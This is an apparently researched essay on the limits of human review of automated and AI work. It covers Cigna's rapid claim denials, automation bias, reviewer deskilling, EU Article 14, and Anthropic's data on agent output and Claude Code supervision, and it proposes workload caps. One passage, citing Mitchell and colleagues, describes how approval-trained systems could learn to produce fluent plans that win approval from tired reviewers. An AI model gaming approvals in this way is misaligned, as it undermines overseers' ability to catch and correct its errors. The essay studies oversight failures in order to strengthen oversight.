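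Suppose the desk keeps 1,000 test questions and an expert needs 15 minutes to write the criteria for each. The initial work takes 250 hours, and updates take 25 hours a month if a tenth of the questions go out of date each month. Labelling 400 random tickets a month takes another 40 hours, and judging 20 examples of each of five new kinds of request takes ten. The monthly total is 75 hours, a little under half of a full-time job. It would be the same at 50,000 tickets a day as at 5,000, unless the larger volume brought more kinds of request.

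## Insurance claims reviewed in seconds at Cigna

Paying for 75 hours of human review a month is worthwhile only if the reviewers spend that time reading. Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had a doctor sign off on every denial that one of its claims systems proposed. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Their review was a form of correction, because the doctor was the last person who could stop a wrong denial before it reached the patient.

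### How claims reached the doctors

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the procedure on a bill is on Cigna's list of accepted tests and treatments for the patient's diagnosis. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials of these claims in batches without opening the patient's file. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

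Cigna disputes this. It says a physician individually reviews each unmatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* in Becker's Payer Issues. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that summarizes both sides' cases, Cigna's lawyers say the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. They call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but do not offer another.

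Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 30,000 hours at six minutes each, or about 125 doctors working six productive hours a day for the two months. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in that time, about 3,000 every working day, according to the internal spreadsheet ProPublica saw. Even if the true average were ten times the reported 1.2 seconds, a doctor would have had 12 seconds per claim, far too little to study a medical record.

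Cigna had a financial reason to keep reviews short. Former executives said that a conventional denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about the same, so Cigna had simply paid for them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year as a result and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so a careful review of each denial would probably have cost more than it saved.

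A longer review doesn't guarantee a better decision. Cigna denied Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, coverage for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

### Why a rule-based system bears on AI

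Cigna says PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm to reject claims*. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A fixed matching rule is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna is right that this one is not AI, because the software applied a list that people wrote.

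A doctor signed each denial, so on paper human review covered 100 percent of them. Cigna met the capacity condition by letting the review time per claim fall almost to zero. The weakness was in this human step, and a company could run it the same way with a language model in place of the list. That would be riskier. An expert can inspect a list of codes once and find the bad entries, but a language model may handle two similar claims differently, so someone has to read the individual outputs to find its mistakes.

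Patients could still appeal, which is a form of explicit feedback. But Cigna expected only 5 percent to do so, and those who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The same problem affects other insurers. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 percent of the denials and won more than 80 percent of the appeals. Appeals therefore overturned roughly a tenth of all the denials, but the share that were wrong could be far higher, because nobody appealed the other 88 percent.

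UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over a tool that does make predictions from data. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient should need. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, patients won about 90 percent of appeals but appealed only 0.2 percent of denials, so the "90 percent error rate" in many headlines describes a tiny and unusual group. A 2023 target called for keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the tool's projection, and staff who missed it could be disciplined, which gave them a reason to agree with the software whatever they thought of the case.

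### The lawsuit and the rules on human review

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors had done so. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, writing that their wording does not allow an algorithm to make the decision just because a medical director "pushes the button".

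That ruling was based on the patients' allegations, which the judge had to assume were true at that stage. He let them pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to manage the plans in their interest, but dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment. He also found no genuine dispute that the claims of three of the six patients had never gone through PxDx. Cigna's evidence was that the system always generates a particular letter and that there was no such letter for these three patients.

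By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial was then scheduled for November 30, 2027. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reported that the plaintiffs asked the court on October 30, 2026 to let them represent a class of three million people. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided how long Cigna's doctors spent on the claims or whether that was enough.

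California has since made its rules more explicit. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI or other software deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make that decision, though the law doesn't set a minimum time for it. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible in each case.

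### What happens when reviewers have less time

The best evidence on review time is the patent study that Naito cites. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) followed individual US patent examiners through successive promotions. A promotion typically cuts the hours allotted per application by around a tenth, because the patent office expects senior examiners to work faster. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were weaker.

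The study followed the same examiners throughout, so the change can't be explained by careless examiners preferring easier posts. The examiners were also gaining experience, which should have improved their work. But promotion also brings more independence from supervisors, so the lost hours may not explain the whole change.

Hurried reviewers took the easier option both in this study and at Cigna. A patent examiner has to search for evidence and write out reasons to reject an application, so granting it is less work. At Cigna, denying a claim was less work because the software had already prepared the denial. Naito infers from the study that review becomes more lenient when time is short, but Cigna's doctors were not lenient with patients. A support worker short of time will likewise take the easier option and send the AI agent's draft, whether it approves or refuses a refund.

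People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Follow-up experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 suggested that people could still see the rare targets as well as before but had become too ready to decide that nothing was there. Reading a support ticket differs from scanning an image, but people who review an AI system's work may also catch a smaller share of its errors as the error rate falls.

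A plausible draft makes checking harder still. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 practicing doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients, including four with planted errors. The doctors caught only about a third of the errors on average, and just one caught all four. They sent between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited.

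The study is small and had no comparison group answering without AI, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes the drafts caused. The doctors may also behave differently with real patients than in a simulation. Still, they were qualified and were reading messages in their own field, and their detection rate was far below the 90 percent accuracy that Chatrath and colleagues assumed for reviewers in the clinical audit.

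### When checking more catches less

Because of these effects, a fixed team can catch fewer errors when it reviews more cases. Suppose the ten reviewers at the 5,000-ticket support desk have 60 hours a day between them, and 250 of the day's answers are wrong. A risk score determines which tickets they see first. The detection rates below are invented, but as in the evidence, they fall as the time per ticket shrinks and errors become rarer.

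| Tickets reviewed | Time for each | Wrong answers among them | Share noticed | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 minutes | 160 | 90% | 144 |
| 1,200 | 3 minutes | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| 5,000 | 43 seconds | 250 | 10% | 25 |

When the number of tickets doubles from 600 to 1,200, reviewers see 25 percent more wrong answers, but the share they notice falls by a third. Sending more tickets would have helped if detection had fallen only to 80 percent, because reviewers would then have caught 160 wrong answers. A manager therefore needs to know how detection changes with workload before increasing coverage, and few companies measure this.

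The rushed review would also distort the desk's measured error rate. If reviewers checked all 5,000 tickets and found 25 errors, they would report a rate of 0.5 percent, a tenth of the true rate. The report would look more trustworthy than one based on a sample because it covered every ticket. In Naito's model, too, the errors an institution observes depend on the detection rate, so a fall in reported errors can mean better outputs or worse review.

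*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* models a reviewer's accuracy as changing with the number of cases they have already handled, and takes that into account when deciding whether to send them another. Most methods for dividing cases between software and people assume that a reviewer is equally accurate all day. To use a fatigue-aware method, a desk would first need detection rates for its own reviewers at different points in a shift.

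### Whether oversight erodes skill

Reviewers can recover from fatigue overnight, but not from losing the skill to do the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI gradually damages the abilities it depends on. To judge an AI agent's work, people need to know the task well, stay alert and understand what the agent is doing. Once the agent does the task, they get less practice at it and have fewer reasons to look for evidence or consider alternatives. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, explaining that the better a machine is, the less prepared its operator will be for the rare case that needs a person.

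Mitchell and colleagues add that weak review can damage training. If a company trains a system on approvals as signs of success, a tired reviewer who approves fluent plans without reading them will teach it to produce more fluent plans, even if the developer doesn't intend this. Confident summaries that are easy to skim would then earn more approvals, giving reviewers even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a potential risk and do not demonstrate it in a working system, but OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up clicks makes it plausible.

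Much of their evidence for skill loss is self-reports and short studies, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured skill loss more directly in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced the system and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the drop. The doctors also worked alongside AI, which is not quite the same as reviewing its output.

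One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues respond to is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an AI agent takes actions for a person to authorize, often several in quick succession. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the systems change. The difference in workload is real, but it doesn't show how large or lasting the loss of skill is. The objection will remain reasonable until someone tracks reviewers for several years.

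Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these tools help, but point out that people have to read an explanation critically to benefit from it, and that a wrong explanation can make them trust a wrong answer. An interface also can't fix a shift that is too long. This reply is persuasive. At Cigna, a clearer screen would have made little difference to a doctor with 3,000 claims to clear that day.

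The most ambitious objection is that AI will become so well aligned with human wishes that close oversight will be unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this and that users' wishes can conflict. They also argue that training on people's preferences may not produce such alignment, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less careful. They would train on approvals only after auditing them against a separate measure of review quality.

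### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
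- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

A separate article requires the companies that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

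Article 14 describes the right abilities, but it sets no minimum review time, maximum caseload or required detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such rules rarely address whether a person can realistically meet them at every decision. A company could train its staff about automation bias, give them an override button and still send each of them 3,000 cases a day. The company would struggle to argue that this oversight was effective, but a regulator would need records of review times and missed errors to prove it ineffective.

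PxDx would probably fall outside the Act, which does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people. The Act's high-risk list also includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but not the handling of private claims. An ordinary support desk is unlikely to be on the list either, so most companies in this position will have to set their own standards.

### Workload limits, rotation and planted errors

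The simplest remedy is to cap the number of cases per reviewer. The patent study supports this indirectly, since it shows what happened when review time fell, but it did not test a cap. Total workload may not be the only thing to limit. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied alert fatigue among primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a computer reminder dropped by 30 percent for each additional reminder received during a patient's visit. Repeated reminders lowered acceptance further, but the researchers found no effect of workload as such. A support desk might therefore gain as much from removing pointless or duplicate flags as from shortening the queue.

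A cap works only if the company doesn't also reward speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. The same data could have served as a warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They caution that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that staff will adapt to any target. If a company requires six minutes per ticket, some reviewers will read for one minute and leave the ticket open for the other five.

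Rotation has a longer history but mixed results. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, but alternating half-hours of watching and rest largely prevented this. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested another way to manage fatigue in English breast screening. The second of two readers went through each batch of scans in the opposite order from the first, so that the two would be tired for different cases. Among about 1.2 million women, this did not change the rate of cancer detection.

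The trial suggests that a support desk with short sessions and skilled staff may gain little from more elaborate schedules. It does not show that people can review all day without getting worse, because the batches averaged only about 32 women and the readers were specialists. Rotation may also benefit reviewers' skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, which at a support desk would mean answering some tickets from scratch. They give no measured effect, but the practice adds little work where support workers already handle difficult tickets.

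Planted errors test directly whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports have long used software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. A support desk could do the same with wrong answers, as long as it removed them before they reached customers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error should be given a break, a different task or retraining.

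Some evidence suggests that the practice can also improve detection. In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, several attempts to make people more careful with rare targets failed. A short burst of training with common targets and immediate feedback worked, and people remained more careful when targets became rare again. Planting an occasional error in a normal day's work, without feedback, may do much less.

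Suppose each of the desk's ten reviewers checks 60 tickets a day, two of which contain planted errors. The tests take 3 percent of the review time, or two hours a day across the team, and add up to 400 in 20 working days. If the reviewers catch 280, their detection rate is 70 percent, give or take 4.5 points. For a single reviewer with 40 tests, the margin is about 14 points, which is too wide to rank reviewers but narrow enough to identify someone who approves nearly everything.

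The desk can use the result to correct its other figures. If a random audit finds errors in 3.5 percent of answers and reviewers notice 70 percent of errors, the true rate is about 5 percent, assuming they raise no false alarms. The correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. An absurd refund amount would be too easy to spot and would overstate the share of real errors that reviewers catch. The desk should instead plant mistakes its AI agent has actually made, such as quoting last year's refund period in an otherwise correct reply.

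## AI agents producing more than staff can read at Anthropic

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an employee may have several AI agents working at once, each stopping occasionally for an answer or approval. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Most of the evidence from Anthropic is about correction, because employees read the output to catch mistakes and redirect the work before anyone relies on it.

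The study drew on staff records, data on AI use, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that the researchers calculated the ratio of AI agent hours to employee hours by assuming a 40-hour week for employees and adding up the running time of all the agents, including the subagents that handle parts of a task. One request can therefore produce several agent hours in a single hour. In research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. These ratios show how much activity there is to supervise, but agents that run for six times as many hours as employees work don't necessarily do six times as much useful work.

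Anthropic sells these products and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the study. It also uses its own models far more heavily than most companies do, and Wilmers and colleagues caution against applying the results to the wider labor market.

### More text than anyone can read

Some press accounts say that reading all the agents' output would take about half a working week, and others say more than half. The study's summary gives half a week, but only for non-technical employees. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) relays the study's figures by department, which assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

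| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading a week's output at an ordinary speed for prose would take an engineer 424 hours, but a week has only 168. An engineer who set aside ten hours a week for reading would cover 2.4 percent of the output. A thorough review would take even longer, because checking code is slower than reading prose.

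Much of the output probably needs no review, however, so the amount of text is a poor guide to how many results someone has to check. An AI agent working on code writes commands, notes and abandoned attempts along with the final result. Finance staff would need more than a full week to read what their AI agents write, yet the number of invoices processed per accounts payable employee rose by a factor of only 1.4 between December 2025 and May 2026.

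Financial Express reports that commits, which are saved sets of changes to code, also rose about 5.1 times per engineer over the same period. Contracts processed per legal employee rose 3.1 times, and deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7 times. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that output rose sharply after adoption. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, and those with ambitious projects may have had more reason to adopt them.

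Diario TI reports that the researchers found no difference between human-written and AI-written code on several signs of later correction or removal. This is some evidence that engineers can leave most of the output unread without harm, but these signs would miss any faults that nobody has found yet.

### Why the AI agents spend most of their time waiting

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that about 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. That is plausible, but the 80 percent figure is weak evidence for it, because any sessions left open overnight or during meetings would add waiting time even if the employee had attention to spare.

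A careful employee who is using only one AI agent and is not overloaded could also produce that figure. If the agent works for 45 seconds and the employee then takes three minutes to read the result and write the next instruction, the agent is waiting for 80 percent of the session.

Human feedback becomes a bottleneck when an employee runs several sessions at once. Suppose each AI agent works for six minutes at a time and each response takes the employee three minutes. Three sessions fill the employee's time, at 20 responses an hour. Ten sessions produce no more output, because the employee still gives only 20 responses an hour and each agent waits for 24 minutes out of every 30. To keep all ten agents running without a queue, the employee would have to give each response in 40 seconds.

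An idle AI agent may therefore mean that its user is still reading properly. Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping the AI agents busy matters to the business. A manager who tries to reduce waiting could easily do so by shortening reviews, which would do more damage than the waiting.

Employees have tried to save attention by building tools to manage their AI agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that meta-work rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29 percent. These are shares of sessions, not working hours, but they suggest supervision is taking up more of the job.

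The tools include AI agents that review other agents' work and one that triages their requests, which do not reflect how urgent they are. One engineer compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed when they need help opening a juice box as when they are bleeding. Hochstein connects this to a paper from more than twenty years ago, in which Gary Klein and colleagues argued that automation has to track what people are doing and intending to work well with them. For example, software that cannot detect when its user is busy will interrupt at bad moments.

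Anthropic is also hiring fewer people who might become its future reviewers. Junior staff fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires, and managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy. This shift may raise the average quality of review today, but Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones.

### Approving less and interrupting more

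Users outside Anthropic also give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, from late 2025 to early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent.

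More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users supervise by exception, letting the agent work while they watch and stepping in when something goes wrong. New users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, because they can already refuse each one. Supervising by exception takes less attention per action and could be just as safe, provided the user notices the problem in time.

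The same numbers could also reflect a lapse of attention. The Decoder notes that experienced users give Claude more freedom but do not intervene much more often, and even they interrupt only about 9 percent of turns. Many interruptions are also unrelated to errors. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions, and stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. If the same breakdown applies to experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3 percent of turns.

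The 3 percent figure excludes corrections made after a turn ends. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user can easily wait for the result and correct it in the next message. The measure is more informative for long turns, where an early interruption can prevent a lot of wasted work. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

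The difference between new and experienced users may also partly reflect who keeps using the tool rather than how people's habits change. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more confident programmers from the start.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This gives some support to the favorable reading, since staff would have less to correct if the tool succeeded more often. But interventions would also have fallen if staff had stopped looking closely, and the success rate is not an independent check because Claude made the study's classifications.

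Evidence is less reassuring from Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build on Claude. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex ones. This may be partly because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, and partly because experienced users may account for a larger share of complex tasks. Even so, people appear to check a smaller share of the work on the tasks that are hardest to judge.

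People who are asked to approve every action may not review each one carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Most of the requests were probably for safe commands, so even careful reviewers would have approved most of them. To find out whether users were paying attention, Anthropic would need to know how often they refused the commands they should have refused.

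Auto mode lets Claude work for longer without asking for permission. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and has made it the default on several plans. Anthropic makes money when customers leave its models running, so an outside test would be more convincing. The February figures are now a less useful guide to current behavior, because most new users no longer start with full manual approval.

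Removing the permission requests may only move the reviewing to a later stage. At business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they become part of the product. If each review took as long as before, the customers' engineers would spend about 25 percent more time reviewing.

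A record of how many mistakes people catch under each style of supervision would settle the dispute between the two readings. Anthropic's interruption and approval rates do not measure this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes that AI developers publish measures of how well people oversee AI agents' actions. It also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

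### How much time extra reviewers buy

A company whose staff cannot keep up could hire more reviewers. Naito works out how long the review load (the number of outputs times the time each takes) would then stay within review capacity. Suppose the load is W hours a day now and grows by a share g each year. After t years it will be W(1 + g)ᵗ. If capacity stays at C, the load reaches it when:

W(1 + g)ᵗ = C, so t = ln(C/W) / ln(1 + g)

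Multiplying capacity by κ adds a fixed amount of time:

extra years = ln κ / ln(1 + g)

With load growing 30 percent a year, doubling the reviewers (κ = 2) delays the point at which load exceeds what they can read by 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years. Doubling them again adds another 2.6 years but costs twice as much as the first doubling.

Engineers' commits at Anthropic grew much faster than that. If the review load grew fivefold every six months, it would grow 25-fold in a year, and doubling the number of reviewers would cover about 2.6 months of growth.

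| One-time change | Load grows 30% a year | Load grows fivefold every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many reviewers | 2.6 years | 2.6 months |
| Ten times as many reviewers | 8.8 years | 8.6 months |
| 95% less review per output | 11.4 years | 11.2 months |

The right-hand column is an illustration, not a forecast. Commits can vary greatly in size, and a jump during the months when a company adopts a new tool may not continue. The formula also leaves out the commits that new hires add. The figure is per engineer, so if engineers review each other's code, each new engineer adds review capacity but also adds five times as many commits as an engineer did six months earlier. Hiring more engineers therefore doesn't improve the balance unless some of them mainly review.

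Naito also considers steady hiring. Suppose a support desk's ten reviewers have 60 hours a day and currently need only 30 of them. If the load grows 30 percent a year and the desk hires no one, they run out of time in 2.6 years. If the desk adds two reviewers a year, they have enough time for about five and a half years. By then the desk has 21 reviewers and would need six or seven more the next year. Only a workforce that grows as fast as the load can keep up indefinitely.

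Slowing the growth is more effective than a one-time increase in capacity. If the same desk cut the growth rate from 30 to 15 percent, its original ten reviewers could keep up for five years instead of 2.6. If it stopped the growth entirely, they could keep up indefinitely.

Naito argues that greater accuracy will not reduce the need for checking enough if the volume of AI answers grows faster than the error rate falls. A desk that gives 5,000 answers a day with a 4 percent error rate gives 200 wrong answers. If volume grows fivefold and the error rate falls to 1 percent, it gives 250. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the consequences of the errors. Naito is concerned with fields such as patents and medicine, where the total number of serious errors matters. For a support desk, the change might reasonably count as an improvement, because each customer is a quarter as likely to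 get a wrong answer.

The formula also applies only where review load grows with volume, as it does when people check outputs to correct them. It usually doesn't apply when people review outputs to measure or teach the system, because neither purpose requires much more review when extra customers ask the same questions.

### Who decides how much there is to review

Naito's argument depends on outsiders setting the volume. Anyone can file a patent application or submit a research paper, and AI makes both much easier to write. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The office could not have prevented the surge by running less of its own software.

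A company can decide how much work its own AI agents do. Anthropic's employees start the sessions that produce the code, and they don't have to start more than they can supervise. Naito makes an exception for the similar case of AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls the caseload and better supervision may keep pace. Naito's argument also excludes outputs that software can check. Automated tests can check part of what a program does, but not whether it was the right program to write.

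The model therefore does not show that Anthropic must lose control of its review load, which would exceed what reviewers can handle only if managers allowed it to.

A company has limited control over the volume of AI-generated work because the people who start the work are often not the ones who review it. An engineer benefits from an extra pull request, while a colleague spends time reading it. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. More people can now create such work, too. Financial Express reports that coding sessions among non-technical employees rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. A salesperson built a customized dashboard in three to four hours, and somebody may have to check code like that if other staff depend on it. Without a limit, each department can keep sending work to the company's reviewers, much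 as outside applicants keep sending applications to a patent office.

A support desk has less control over its volume of interactions than an engineering team, because customers decide when to write. It can still choose which requests its AI agent answers. Its finite number of customers also loosely limits how much the volume can grow, although customers with their own AI assistants might write more often and at greater length.

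People could also review only irreversible actions. In Anthropic's February study, just 0.8 percent of actions through the programming interface appeared irreversible, so people would have 125 times fewer actions to check. By Naito's formula, that one-time reduction would offset 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year, or 18 months if the load grew fivefold every six months. This approach suits coding because engineers can undo most changes before a product reaches its users. It suits customer support less well, because Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and a support desk's AI agent does that 5,000 times a day.

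### Limiting the work that enters review

Naito proposes a system called Flow-by-Flow that limits reviewers' load directly. An institution sets how many hours its reviewers may spend each week reviewing at the required depth. Unfinished work waits until the following week, so a surge in submissions lengthens the queue without shortening the reviews.

Fixing the hours protects the quality of review, but the queue can still grow without limit. If reviewers have 60 hours a day, and demand starts at that level and grows 30 percent a year, they can handle only 46 percent of it after three years. The institution must then choose what to leave out or accept ever longer delays. Naito argues that this is better than letting every review get worse without anyone noticing, because managers and applicants can at least see the choice and dispute it.

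The system decides which submissions go straight into the queue by counting features that tend to make review slower. For a patent application, these include the number of claims and the length of the text. Each count is divided by the typical count for past submissions to give x, and the score is:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

The weights w reflect how much each feature adds to review time. A company could apply the same formula to code. Suppose a typical change affects 40 lines in two files, and both weights are 1. A change that affects 200 lines in six files scores 5 × 3 = 15. A change of 400 lines in one file scores 10, because the "max" stops the small number of files from lowering the score.

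Low-scoring submissions from people still within their allowance go straight to the reviewers. Others face an extra requirement, and Naito suggests making a verified person wait for each one. A fee would be simpler, but a rich applicant could pay it thousands of times. This matters less inside a company, because managers can refuse to let one team use all the review time.

Counting takes little effort and needs no judgment about whether the work is good, but people adapt to whatever is counted. After the European Patent Office introduced higher fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Patent descriptions have grown longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but hardly at all for length. Engineers could likewise split a large change into several small ones. The score combines several features to make this harder, but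 Naito acknowledges that nobody has tested such a combined score against actual review times. A company that records how long its reviews take could run that test fairly easily.

In Naito's simulations, load exceeded capacity a median of three years later with Flow-by-Flow than with better supervision alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if the system's effect on load faded within about six years. These results come from assumed ranges of growth and behavior, so they show how the idea could work but don't establish how well it would.

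In 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before formal publication, began rejecting review articles and position papers that had not already been peer reviewed. It was receiving too many of them, largely because of AI-assisted writing. In 2026, as Naito notes, arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month.

A cap of two papers per person restricts only those who would have submitted three or more, and it limits the total only if the number of people submitting is also fixed.

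A company knows how many employees it has, so it can limit how much each one submits to match the time available for review. Suppose a team of 20 engineers has 60 hours a week for reviewing code, and a change takes 30 minutes to review properly. The team can review 120 changes a week, or six per engineer. If AI agents let each engineer produce 30 changes a week, reviewing all 600 would leave six minutes per change. With a limit of six, the engineers would have to decide which changes are worth half an hour of a colleague's time.
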